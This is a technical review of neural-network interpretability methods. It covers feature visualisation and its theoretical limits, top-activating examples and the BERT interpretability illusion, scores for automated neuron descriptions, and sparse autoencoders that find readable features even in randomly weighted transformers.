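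Both images could score close to 0, so the check does not distinguish between them. A researcher could distinguish them by switching off the earlier units that the synthetic image activates most, then measuring the response to photographs. In this example, switching off the fur unit lowers the response to a cat from 2 to 1, but switching off the fine-pattern unit has no effect.

Layout may also lower the scores, because the correlations compare activations position by position. Synthetic images often repeat a motif across the whole frame, whereas a photograph may contain one object in the middle. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the images score badly simply because they are unlike the training data. They used NINCO, a collection of photographs of objects that belong to none of the network's training classes. Except in the last few layers, two photographs of the same unfamiliar class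 still produced more similar activations than a synthetic image and a photograph of the same familiar class did. The researchers acknowledge that the synthetic images could be much less like the training data than the NINCO photographs are.

The higher scores in the last third of the network are only mildly reassuring. The search raises the activation of a unit in the last layer, so one would expect some agreement in the layers just before it. Even a high score throughout the network would not guarantee that viewers interpret the image correctly. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network trained on images of cows that always stand on grass. A realistic synthetic image of a cow on grass would score highly, but a viewer would probably decide that the unit detects cows.

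The check therefore showed that the synthetic image is not good evidence of what the network uses in photographs, at least for class units in one old network. Such images may still contain some information about the unit. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone can alter a network to make its synthetic images misleading while hardly changing its behaviour on photographs, so they advise outside auditors not to rely on these images.

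### Different functions with the same maximum

Because a better search might produce images that pass the check, Geirhos and colleagues also asked how much a user could learn from a perfect search. In their setup, the user is given the exact inputs at which a function f is highest and lowest, with its values there, and must predict f(x) for a new input x. Real methods provide less, since a search may miss the true maximum.

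Suppose x is the proportion of a dog's face that is visible, and two units respond to it with activations x¹⁰ and 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰. Both activations rise steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, so the synthetic image for both units is a complete face. But at x = 0.5 the first activation is about 0.001 and the second about 0.999. The user can't tell from the images that the first unit responds only to an almost complete face, while the second responds to a small part of one.

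A user who always guesses the midpoint between the function's minimum and maximum is never wrong by more than half the range, (f_max − f_min)/2. By the theorem, for many classes of function, no method of predicting the function's values from the images can guarantee a smaller maximum error. For any such method and any function f in the class, the class also contains a function f′ that has the same highest and lowest points as f, but for which the method is wrong by at least half the range at some input.

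The proof uses two functions made of straight lines. One stays at its minimum until halfway between the two points and then rises to its maximum. The other has already risen to its maximum by halfway, so the two functions differ there by the whole range. A network of ReLUs can compute both exactly, so the theorem applies to neural networks. The table gives the results for different assumptions about f.

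| What the user knows about f | Can the user reliably predict f(x), at least approximately? | Can the user reliably tell whether f(x) is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or not | No | No |
| It is piecewise linear | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex (curves upwards) | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | No | Only if the limit is small |
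| It is linear with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The result for linear functions with several inputs may seem surprising. Take two pixels with values between 0 and 1, and compare

f = 0.99x1 + 0.01(1 − x2) and g = 0.01x1 + 0.99(1 − x2).

The functions f and g both reach their maximum of 1 when the first pixel is white and the second black, and their minimum of 0 when the colours are reversed. When both pixels are white, f is 0.99 and g is 0.01. Synthesis pushes each pixel to its limit however little that pixel matters, so the resulting image can't show that f depends almost entirely on the first pixel and g on the second.

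Fixing the length of the image, as Erhan and colleagues did, would solve this problem if the pixels could take any value. The best image would then be proportional to the weights, with a large value for the important pixel and a tiny one for the other. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation could make linear functions predictable in a similar way even when pixel values are limited. So although constraints can distort the image, they can also add information if the user knows the constraints and the function is simple enough.

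A limit on the slope can help for a similar reason. If a function of one input rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and its slope never exceeds 1, it must be f(x) = x between those points. But few users of a large network have a guaranteed limit that tight.

Like the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues about saliency scores, this one describes the worst case. It guarantees a large error for some function at some input, but training may not produce such a function, and the input may not be a photograph anyone would use. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are very simple functions, so there is no obvious reason why training would avoid them. However, they leave open how often such functions arise in practice. In some experiments, people have used synthetic images to predict a unit's response better than chance. This is compatible with the theorem, since those units may have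 behaved as people assumed.

I expect many trained units to lie between the extremes of x¹⁰ and 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰, but the picture can't show where.

The theory suggests that simpler units should be easier to interpret, and Geirhos and colleagues found preliminary evidence for this. Among 84 units, people interpreted a unit somewhat better if its gradient changed direction less during the first steps of the search (a rank correlation of −0.36 with the angle of change). They found no relationship between how well people interpreted a unit and a measure of how straight the whole search path was.

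### Newer ways to keep the image natural

Since then, researchers have mostly tried to make the images more like photographs. One method, MACO, treats an image as a sum of wave patterns. It fixes the strength of each wave at its value in a typical photograph and adjusts only the position of each wave. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to draw one image for a group of units that contributed to a prediction.

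In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found that networks often fail to recognise images synthesised to activate a class unit. ResNet50 assigned only 29.4% of the images made with MACO to the intended class, and 21.3% of those made with a method similar to that of Olah and colleagues. This can happen because an image that raises the intended class's score may raise another class's score even more.

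VITAL adjusts the image until the activations in several layers have the same distribution as those from real reference images, rather than maximising an activation. Suppose the same eye appears three times in the synthetic image, so a channel has activations of 9, 1, 8 and 7 at four positions. In a photograph with one eye, the channel's activations are 0, 5, 1 and 0. VITAL sorts both lists and pairs the values by rank, so the targets for 9, 8, 7 and 1 are 5, 1, 0 and 0, which removes two of the three eyes.

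ResNet50 recognised 99.9% of VITAL's class images. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with descriptions, recognised 66.6% of them, compared with 12.9% for MACO and 69.1% for real photographs. But VITAL's reference images for a class are photographs of that class, so a recognisable dog may partly reflect what those photographs have in common rather than what the unit uses. For units inside the network, Görgün and colleagues reduce this problem by weighting activations with LRP, the saliency method that divides an output among the units below. The picture then also depends on how accurately LRP identifies the activations that matter. Because VITAL is designed to match the activations of photographs, a good score on Geirhos and colleagues' check would be weaker evidence for it than for other methods.

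Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, start from a photograph and change the direction of the search instead of adding a penalty. At each step they treat the network as linear around the current image and follow the weights of that linear function. They also let ReLUs that are just below zero pass on part of the signal. Ten steps added ostrich-like necks, eyes and beaks to photographs without ostriches, whereas the ordinary gradient mostly produced noise. The new direction did better than the gradient in 46 of 60 comparisons across several explanation methods and three networks.

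Guided backpropagation also alters the backward calculation and produces clean pictures, so clean pictures alone don't show that this method is faithful. Unlike guided backpropagation, this method produces pictures that change with the chosen class. Starting from a photograph may also keep the earlier activations closer to natural ones, but none of the six measures Satkiewicz and colleagues used tests this.

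Zhou and colleagues replace the single best image with a sample of natural-looking ones. They use a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, and steer it to multiply each image's probability by a factor proportional to exp(βs(x)), where s(x) is the unit's activation on image x and β sets the strength of the steering. Suppose 1% of natural images activate a unit at 3 and the rest at 0. That 1% becomes about 17% of the sample with β = 1, and about 80% with β = 2. Four people rated the clarity of these images for 100 features of DINOv3, a recent vision model. The average rating was 2.92 out of 4, compared with 1.92 for MACO images at a similar level of activation.

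Those ratings measure plausibility. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for natural images can hide unnatural patterns that affect the model. If a unit responds to a faint chequered pattern as well as to wings, their method will tend to show only the wings, and an engineer looking for faults will miss the response to the chequered pattern.

### From a picture to a hypothesis

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and always combining them with other methods. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026), a study of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, shows both the value of such exploration and the risk of relying on it alone. The study visualised single channels and features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few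 features from a large dictionary.

Searches without a starting image ended in noise, so Szokalski and Modrzejewski started from an image the generator had made with the same channel or feature amplified. They then chose the regularisation settings that gave the best-looking images. For one feature, stronger regularisation turned a muddy texture into a clean cable, which matched dataset images that activated the feature. This may well have been an improvement, but choosing settings by eye favours plausible pictures whether or not they are faithful.

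The features gave much clearer pictures than the channels. One channel reached an activation of 14.3, compared with 3 to 5 in normal use, which Szokalski and Modrzejewski took as a sign that the search had found an unnatural peak. But one of their clearest features reached 10.6, compared with a normal maximum of 3 to 4. Both are roughly three times the normal level, so the feature's clearer picture could also come from a peak that normal use never reaches.

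The pictures for that feature showed coloured strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. The dataset images that activated it had no object or texture in common but shared this diagonal composition, which would have been hard to notice without the synthetic pictures. The method was therefore useful for forming the hypothesis that the feature responds to the diagonal. To test this, a researcher could mirror those dataset images, which reverses the diagonal but keeps the content, and measure whether the activation falls.

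## A BERT neuron with a different meaning in each dataset

An image synthesised to activate a unit can contain patterns that never occur in real data. Researchers can avoid this by running a dataset through the network and looking at the items that activate the unit most strongly, its top-activating examples. If the top ten photographs all show snow, they name the unit "snow". The practice is still common. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) used a vision-language model to identify what feature each unit's top 20 images shared.

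Real examples are even more attractive for text, because an input synthesised for a language model usually isn't text. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) synthesised inputs for 924 neurons in BERT. These inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the single word that activated each neuron most, but they were lists of numbers that barely resembled any word. The researchers conclude that a word is a poor interpretation of a neuron, because it reaches only about 3% of the possible activation. But no text can produce those lists of numbers, so the other 97% may never matter in use.

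### Song titles, dated events and briefcases

The examples that most activate a neuron can suggest a convincing but different meaning in each dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT's last layer, where a list of 768 numbers represents a whole sentence, and treated each number as the activation of one neuron. The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In the top sentences from novels, characters took a document out of a briefcase, a business card from a pocket or a walkie-talkie out of a coat.

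The network was the same each time. Someone who had looked only at Quora would probably have named the neuron "song titles".

To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues used 624,712 sentences from four corpora: the Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text and the novels. Two annotators read each set of ten sentences and looked for a property that at least three of the sentences shared, such as a topic or a similar length. Each set held the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (a sum of all 768 activations with random weights), or random sentences. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether it was top-activating or random.

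| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

On average, the annotators found 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the corpora.

The most important result is that the top sentences for random directions shared a pattern as often as those for individual neurons. A random direction is a random mixture of neurons, and there is no particular reason for training to give it a meaning of its own. So finding a pattern is not evidence that a neuron is specially dedicated to that concept. The low figure for random sentences shows that the top sentences did have something in common, and that the annotators were not simply seeing patterns everywhere.

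The sample is small, with a 95% confidence interval for the neurons of about 61% to 91%, so neurons could be somewhat better or worse than random directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues describe the 25 sets as 25 neurons, but 25 is the total number of sets across all four corpora. If they showed each neuron's sentences from several corpora, they must have examined fewer than 25 neurons.

### Why almost any direction seems to have a meaning

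To see how this result could arise, suppose BERT represented each sentence with two numbers instead of 768. Quora questions about songs lie near (4, 8) and those about programming near (1, 9), while Wikipedia sentences about battles lie near (4, −8) and those about censuses near (1, −9). A neuron whose activation equals the first number is most active for songs on Quora and battles on Wikipedia, at about 4 in both cases. Subtracting the first number from the second gives another direction, whose values are highest for programming on Quora and censuses on Wikipedia. Both directions show a clear pattern within each dataset, but neither has the same meaning in both.

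This requires the corpora to occupy separate regions and similar sentences to lie close together. Bolukbasi and colleagues found evidence of both in BERT. A linear classifier could usually identify a sentence's corpus from its activations, and a two-dimensional map of the activations showed separate clusters. To test for closeness, they compared the distances among a set's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours in the corpus. The two sets of distances overlapped more for sets in which annotators had found a pattern (an average overlap score of 0.026, against 0.010 for other sets). They conclude that the patterns come mainly from this local similarity. The difference in overlap is statistically significant overall, but it doesn't show how much of the pattern-finding local similarity explains.

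A few unusual sentences also appeared repeatedly. The most distant 1% of Quora sentences accounted for 48% of the top activations in that dataset, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric accounted for 56 of them. Removing the most distant 1%, or even 10%, did not eliminate the illusion. Annotators also contributed to the illusion. One found an average of 0.56 patterns per set, and another found 1.6.

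Bolukbasi and colleagues call a concept global if moving in one direction through the activation space makes sentences expressing it more common, wherever one starts. A dataset-level concept behaves this way only within the region that one dataset occupies. A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences, with no direction along which the concept steadily becomes more common.

Some global directions seem to exist. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each corpus by a neuron's activation, divided it into fifths and counted how often each of 915 common tokens occurred in each fifth. In a single corpus, the count rose or fell steadily for 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. For about 1.6% of pairs, the count rose steadily in all four corpora or fell steadily in all four. Based on the single-corpus rates, only about 0.06% would be expected to do this if the corpora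 were unrelated. So neurons can have a stable relation to the text, but the tokens involved most often were words like "can", "is" and "was", which reveal little about a sentence's topic.

The top ten sentences can also hide a global concept. If a direction combines ten concepts, each sentence might express a different one, and a reader would see no pattern.

### The rest of the activation range

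Counting words in every fifth of a corpus uses the whole range of a neuron's activations, whereas naming the neuron from its top ten sentences ignores nearly all of them. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much this leaves out for an image network, ResNet-50. They switched off its channels one at a time and recorded how the network's accuracy and errors changed on each of 50,000 photographs. The 15 photographs that activated a channel most accounted for only 0.26% of its total effect on average. The top tenth accounted for 31% and the top half for 77%. Each of the top photographs mattered about nine times as much as an average one, but there were only 15 of them. The total counts both helpful and harmful changes, so it may include many tiny effects that don't need explaining.

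The inputs that activate a unit moderately can be quite different from those that activate it most. Unit 136 in a late layer of ResNet-50 responded most strongly to snow and skiing, but its weaker activations were mostly for dogs and similar animals. A user who named it "snow" would be surprised that switching it off affected how the network classified dogs.

Oikarinen and Weng describe a unit with a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × "dog" + 2 × "cat", fitted to all its activations. For ResNet-50, these descriptions predicted activations on new photographs with an average correlation of 0.38, about twice that of the best earlier method they tested. But when the researchers replaced the real activations with the predicted ones, the descriptions scored only 0.07, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always using the unit's average activation.

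*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) tests the same idea by intervening in language models. Suppressing neurons only in the activation range linked to a concept damaged other concepts less than switching the neurons off completely.

The inputs that activate a neuron least can also be informative. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) screened 1.2 million photographs with a model of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. The least activating photographs showed what suppressed each neuron below its usual level, which the most activating ones could not show. This works less well for a ReLU unit, because it outputs zero for every input that fails to activate it.

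### Scores that reward a wrong description

Large networks have too many units for people to describe by hand. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* presented descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote each description from the text that activated the neuron most. GPT-4 then used the description to predict the neuron's activations, and the researchers scored it by how well the predictions correlated with the real activations. Over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

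Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of these high-scoring descriptions on new sentences. The neurons responded to only 64% of the words or phrases that fitted their descriptions, and only 50% of the words or phrases they responded to fitted. One neuron described as responding to days of the week responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another. Huang and colleagues also transferred a neuron's activation from one sentence to another to see whether the model's answer changed as the description implied. They found no evidence that the neurons affected the answers in this way.

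The original score missed such errors because it used only ten excerpts for each neuron, five top-activating and five random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If 1% of excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts contains it is only about 5%, so the wrong description will usually get a perfect score.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, checked 18 scores for weaknesses of this kind. Suppose a unit responds to pets, and the dataset contains two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall, the share of activating images that fit the description, is 1 for "animal" as well as "pet". Asking people whether a description fits the top examples measures only recall. Precision, the share of fitting images that activate the unit, is 1 for "dog" as well as "pet". Intersection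 over union (IoU) divides the number of images that both fit and activate by the number that do either. It is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

The researchers turned this into two tests, both starting from the correct labels for a unit, which record the inputs that contain its concept. In the first, they deleted half the labels at random to imitate a description that is too narrow. In the second, they added random labels until there were twice as many, to imitate a description that is too broad. A good score should fall in both tests. The table shows how often this happened, averaged over several vision and language models.

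| Score | Fell when labels were deleted | Fell when labels were added | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100% | No |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | No |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
| Correlation on all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
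| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |

AUC measures how well the description picks out the inputs that strongly activate the unit. Inverse AUC measures how well the activation picks out the inputs that fit the description. The mean activation difference compares the unit's average activation on inputs that fit the description with its average on inputs that don't. F1 combines precision and recall. Two other scores, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve, also passed.

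Most of the failures come from rare concepts. If a unit responds to 10 inputs out of 100,000, adding 10 wrong labels lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99.99%, but F1 from 1 to 0.67. Oikarinen and colleagues present the tests as a minimum requirement, so a score that passes could still have other faults. Errors in real descriptions aren't random, but replacing the random additions with real broader categories gave almost the same results.

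### Several descriptions, and several datasets

One way to explain a unit with several meanings is to give it several descriptions. The method in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) takes 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, sorts them into five clusters and has a language model describe each cluster. OpenAI had marked one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM's descriptions of it included quantities, personal experiences and the words "a" and "an".

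For GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five descriptions had an average inverse AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4's single description. However, the five averaged only 0.65, and the best of five descriptions taken from other neurons also scored 0.65. The fair comparison is therefore between 0.85 and 0.65, which is still a clear improvement. But both of PRISM's scores, inverse AUC and the mean activation difference, failed the test with deleted labels, so they may favour descriptions that are too narrow.

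In a human study that used correlation over all inputs, descriptions fit their neurons much less well than tests on top examples would suggest. For *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) paid people to judge 1,000 neuron-description pairs from two image networks. The average correlations for the five methods ranged from 0.12 to 0.19. The best method was a one-concept version of the weighted sums, which members of the same team had invented. The team thinks that it did best because it was the only method fitted to the whole activation range, and that methods based on top examples produce descriptions that are too specific.

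The raters were wrong about 13% of the time, which probably lowered the correlations. If one photograph in 1,000 shows a lizard, a rater with this error rate will wrongly report a lizard in about 130 of the others. The researchers combined the ratings with an image model's estimates to reduce the problem, but some of it may remain.

None of these scores can show that a description holds in only one corpus unless the test includes other corpora. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, resample a dataset 100 times, name the unit each time and report a set of names instead of one. This shows whether a name depends on a few chance examples. But resampling Quora would probably give "song titles" for neuron 221 repeatedly, because every sample would still contain only Quora questions.

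*Position* (2026) argues that an interpretation should also predict what happens on data chosen to separate the supposed concept from whatever usually accompanies it. For neuron 221, that data could be text about songs written in the style of a novel. Karne (2026) ran a test of this kind on features from a sparse autoencoder in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*. Features whose labels described a meaning failed to respond to that meaning up to four times as often in Serbian as in reworded English.

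## Readable features found in random networks

If a unit responds to both snow and dogs, as one in ResNet-50 did, no single label will describe it well. Many researchers now label features instead of units. A feature is a direction in a network's activations that ideally stands for one concept, and a sparse autoencoder can find thousands of them. Researchers usually show each feature on its own page, with examples and a label. However, sparse autoencoders applied to transformers with random weights also find features whose pages look sensible.

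### Why one unit responds to several concepts

A layer with 2,304 units has at most 2,304 directions at right angles to each other, and a language model may well represent more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks fit in more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that reading one feature then also picks up some of the others. This interference does little harm if the features are sparse (each is zero on most inputs), because overlapping features are then rarely active together.

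Two features can share one unit. Suppose the unit's value is h = f1 − f2, where f1 measures how French a text is and f2 how much it resembles a recipe. The next layer can recover f1 as max(0, h) and f2 as max(0, −h), and both are correct unless the text is a recipe written in French. Anyone who looked at the texts that give the unit its highest and lowest values would see two unrelated groups, French texts and recipes.

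A unit can also respond to several concepts without superposition. If a layer has two units and only two features, with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), the features are at right angles, but each unit responds to both.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, give the standard equations. The encoder turns a layer's activations a into a longer list z, with one number per feature:

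z = ReLU(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc).

The decoder rebuilds the activations from that list:

â = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so â is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its number in z, plus a constant. Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ.

The squared error penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The sum penalises using many features or giving them large values, and λ is the weight of this second penalty. Every column of W_dec has length 1, because otherwise training could avoid the second penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the columns.

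Suppose two units represent three features: French in the direction (1, 0), legal language in the direction (0, 1) and recipes in the direction (0.6, 0.8). Both 5 × recipe and 3 × French + 4 × legal reconstruct the activations (3, 4) exactly. The penalty is λ times the sum of the strengths, which gives 5λ and 7λ, so the loss is lower for "recipe". That is correct if the text is a recipe, but wrong if it is a French contract with strengths of 3 and 4. The features that give the lowest loss need not be the ones the network uses.

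Newer designs limit the number of active features directly. TopK keeps only the k largest values in z for each input, and BatchTopK applies the same limit across a batch of inputs. JumpReLU learns an activation threshold for each feature. Matryoshka autoencoders nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.

### What a feature page shows

A typical page, such as those on the public site Neuronpedia, has four parts. The top examples are the excerpts on which the feature is most active, with the active tokens coloured. A histogram shows how often the feature reaches each level of activation, which can reveal whether the top examples are typical. A list of output words shows which next tokens the feature makes more or less likely. Software usually computes this list by multiplying the feature's direction by the matrix that produces the model's final scores. This skips the layers in between,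 so the list for an early feature may have little to do with the feature's actual effect. Finally, a language model writes a short label, usually from the top examples.

Most of the page shows when the feature is active, not what it does. Shi and colleagues describe a test of this from Anthropic's circuits update of May 2026, which used features from cross-layer transcoders (similar to sparse autoencoders). A language model ranked features in groups of three to five with similar pages, by how likely each was to be the one that steered a given prompt. A perfect ranking scored 0 and guessing scored 0.5. The model scored 0.457 with the top examples alone, 0.446 with the output words added, and 0.381 with the top examples and a list of the later features that each one affected. The groups were deliberately difficult, but for these features the model did barely better than guessing with the usual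 page.

### Scoring a label automatically

OpenAI's score for neuron descriptions requires a model to predict exact activations, which takes a lot of compute. Researchers now often use simpler tests. In detection, a language model uses the label to predict which excerpts activate the feature. In fuzzing, certain tokens in the excerpts are marked, and the model predicts whether those are the tokens that activate the feature.

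*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a form of detection. For each of 200 features, GPT-4o-mini wrote a label from up to 15 top examples. A second copy then used the label to judge which of 100 excerpts activated the feature. Fifty did, at various strengths, and the other 50 were random excerpts that did not. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives about 0.5.

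As with OpenAI's score, a label that is much too broad can still do well, because 50 random excerpts may include few or none that fit the label but don't activate the feature.

### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the randomisation test for saliency maps to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on several versions of each model. One version had random numbers in every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. Another was random except for the trained embeddings, which give each token its starting list of numbers, and the trained matrix that produces the final scores. A third was the model before training. As a control,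 they used the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token occurred.

For the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. On standard measures of reconstruction, the trained and random versions were also much closer to each other than either was to the control. For the 70-million-parameter model, the random versions' label scores were relatively low, but the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew. This fits an earlier experiment on a one-layer transformer, in which label scores distinguished a trained network from a random one.

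The sample pages could easily mislead a viewer. In a model with trained embeddings and otherwise random weights, one feature was active on the word "tasks". Its label described nouns for responsibilities or jobs, often in a professional setting, although one of the top three examples was about the tasks of mitochondria. In a fully random model, a feature was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and its label described people or entities with authority over something. In the trained model, one feature had a label about economics, development and business, but its top three examples all contained the phrase "Economic Development". A viewer can't tell from these examples whether the feature responds to economics or only to that phrase.

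### Preserved structure or added structure

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations, one of which is that text already has sparse structure and random networks preserve it. If the activations are a = Dz, with only a few non-zero numbers in z, multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wa = (WD)z. The directions change, but z stays the same. A random network that gives "tasks" the same embedding every time can therefore still have a direction for "tasks" many layers later.

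The other explanation is that random networks add sparse structure. Heap and colleagues passed two kinds of synthetic data, sums of a few features and plain noise, through small random networks with a ReLU layer. Beforehand, autoencoders could describe the sums much more sparsely than the noise at the same accuracy. Afterwards, the difference was much smaller, which suggests that the random networks had made even noise look sparse. They did not determine which explanation matters more in random transformers.

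Added structure could help explain the good reconstructions, but it seems less able to explain the readable labels. A label needs a stable connection to words. The control had no such connection and scored close to chance. This evidence is only indirect, because the control passed noise through trained weights.

### Measures that separate trained from random

Features in trained and random models differ in how many different tokens activate them. Heap and colleagues calculated each token's share of a feature's total activation over its top examples, then took the entropy of those shares, −Σ pₜ log pₜ. Using base-2 logarithms, a feature active only on "tasks" has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, the average entropy rose in later layers. In random models, it was usually lower and did not rise. High entropy alone is not a good sign,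 because the control had it too. But some features in the trained model had both high entropy and good label scores, which suggests that they responded to a meaning that several words share.

Trained and random networks are easier to tell apart on tasks with known answers. Shi and colleagues report an experiment in which Karvonen and colleagues trained autoencoders on a transformer that predicts chess moves. They used the features to work out where the pieces were, and scored 0.85 for the trained transformer and 0.01 for a random one. Linear classifiers trained directly on the activations scored 0.98. The results also depended on whether pieces on their starting squares counted. In the first layer of the trained model, where other tests found little information about the board, features scored 0.52 with those pieces included and 0.01 without them. Heap and colleagues caution that chess is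 very different from language, where many concepts have a word of their own.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, found a difference without looking at any text. They calculated how evenly a dictionary's F features share its d dimensions. Each feature has a share hᵢ between 0 and 1, called its leverage, and the shares add up to d. The measure is

R = d / (F(F − d)) × (Σ 1/hᵢ − F),

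which is 1 when all the shares are equal. For four features in two dimensions, shares of 0.5 each give 1, and shares of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 give about 1.19. Autoencoders trained on a random copy of a model had values between 1.0038 and 1.0065, and the measure separated them from those trained on the original in all ten layers tested. Across 40 matrices from trained models, the values ranged from 1.0055 to 1.2018. The two ranges overlap slightly, and only one model had a random copy, so there is no general threshold yet. The measure also can't identify which features are meaningful.

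Some other methods find no readable features in random networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in a transformer's own dimensions, without an autoencoder. In random versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, its unsupervised search found none out of 200. In a random Mistral 7B, it found one, which was active on unrelated tokens such as "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo".

### Autoencoders with random parts

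Korznikov and colleagues first tested autoencoders on synthetic data with known features. These true features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and each data point combined about 20 of them. The autoencoders could represent 3,200 features, with a target of 20 active. A true feature counted as recovered if some decoder column had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. When every feature was equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 features. TopK recovered 99.9%, which shows that the features could be recovered in this case. Good reconstruction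 is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with three partly random baselines. The language model, mainly Gemma-2-2B, was always fully trained. The frozen decoder keeps its random feature directions while training adjusts the encoder. The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random directions, but training can move each one as long as its cosine similarity to its starting direction stays at or above 0.8. The frozen encoder keeps its random weights, which largely determine which inputs activate each feature, while training adjusts the activation thresholds and the decoder.

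The main scores, with the baseline first, are 0.87 and 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 and 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 for editing. Probing picks the feature that best separates texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment, and measures how accurately that feature classifies new texts. Editing transfers feature values from one input to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there, and the score averages its success on these two requirements.

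The probing score comes from the frozen-decoder baseline, and the editing score comes from the soft-frozen-decoder baseline. The table gives the full results for BatchTopK in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
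| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No baseline matches the trained autoencoder in every column. Across three layers of two models, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in 21 of 30 single-feature probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. In the two other layers, almost every version scored between 0.48 and 0.53 on editing. These scores are not very informative, because an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 by meeting one requirement and failing the other.

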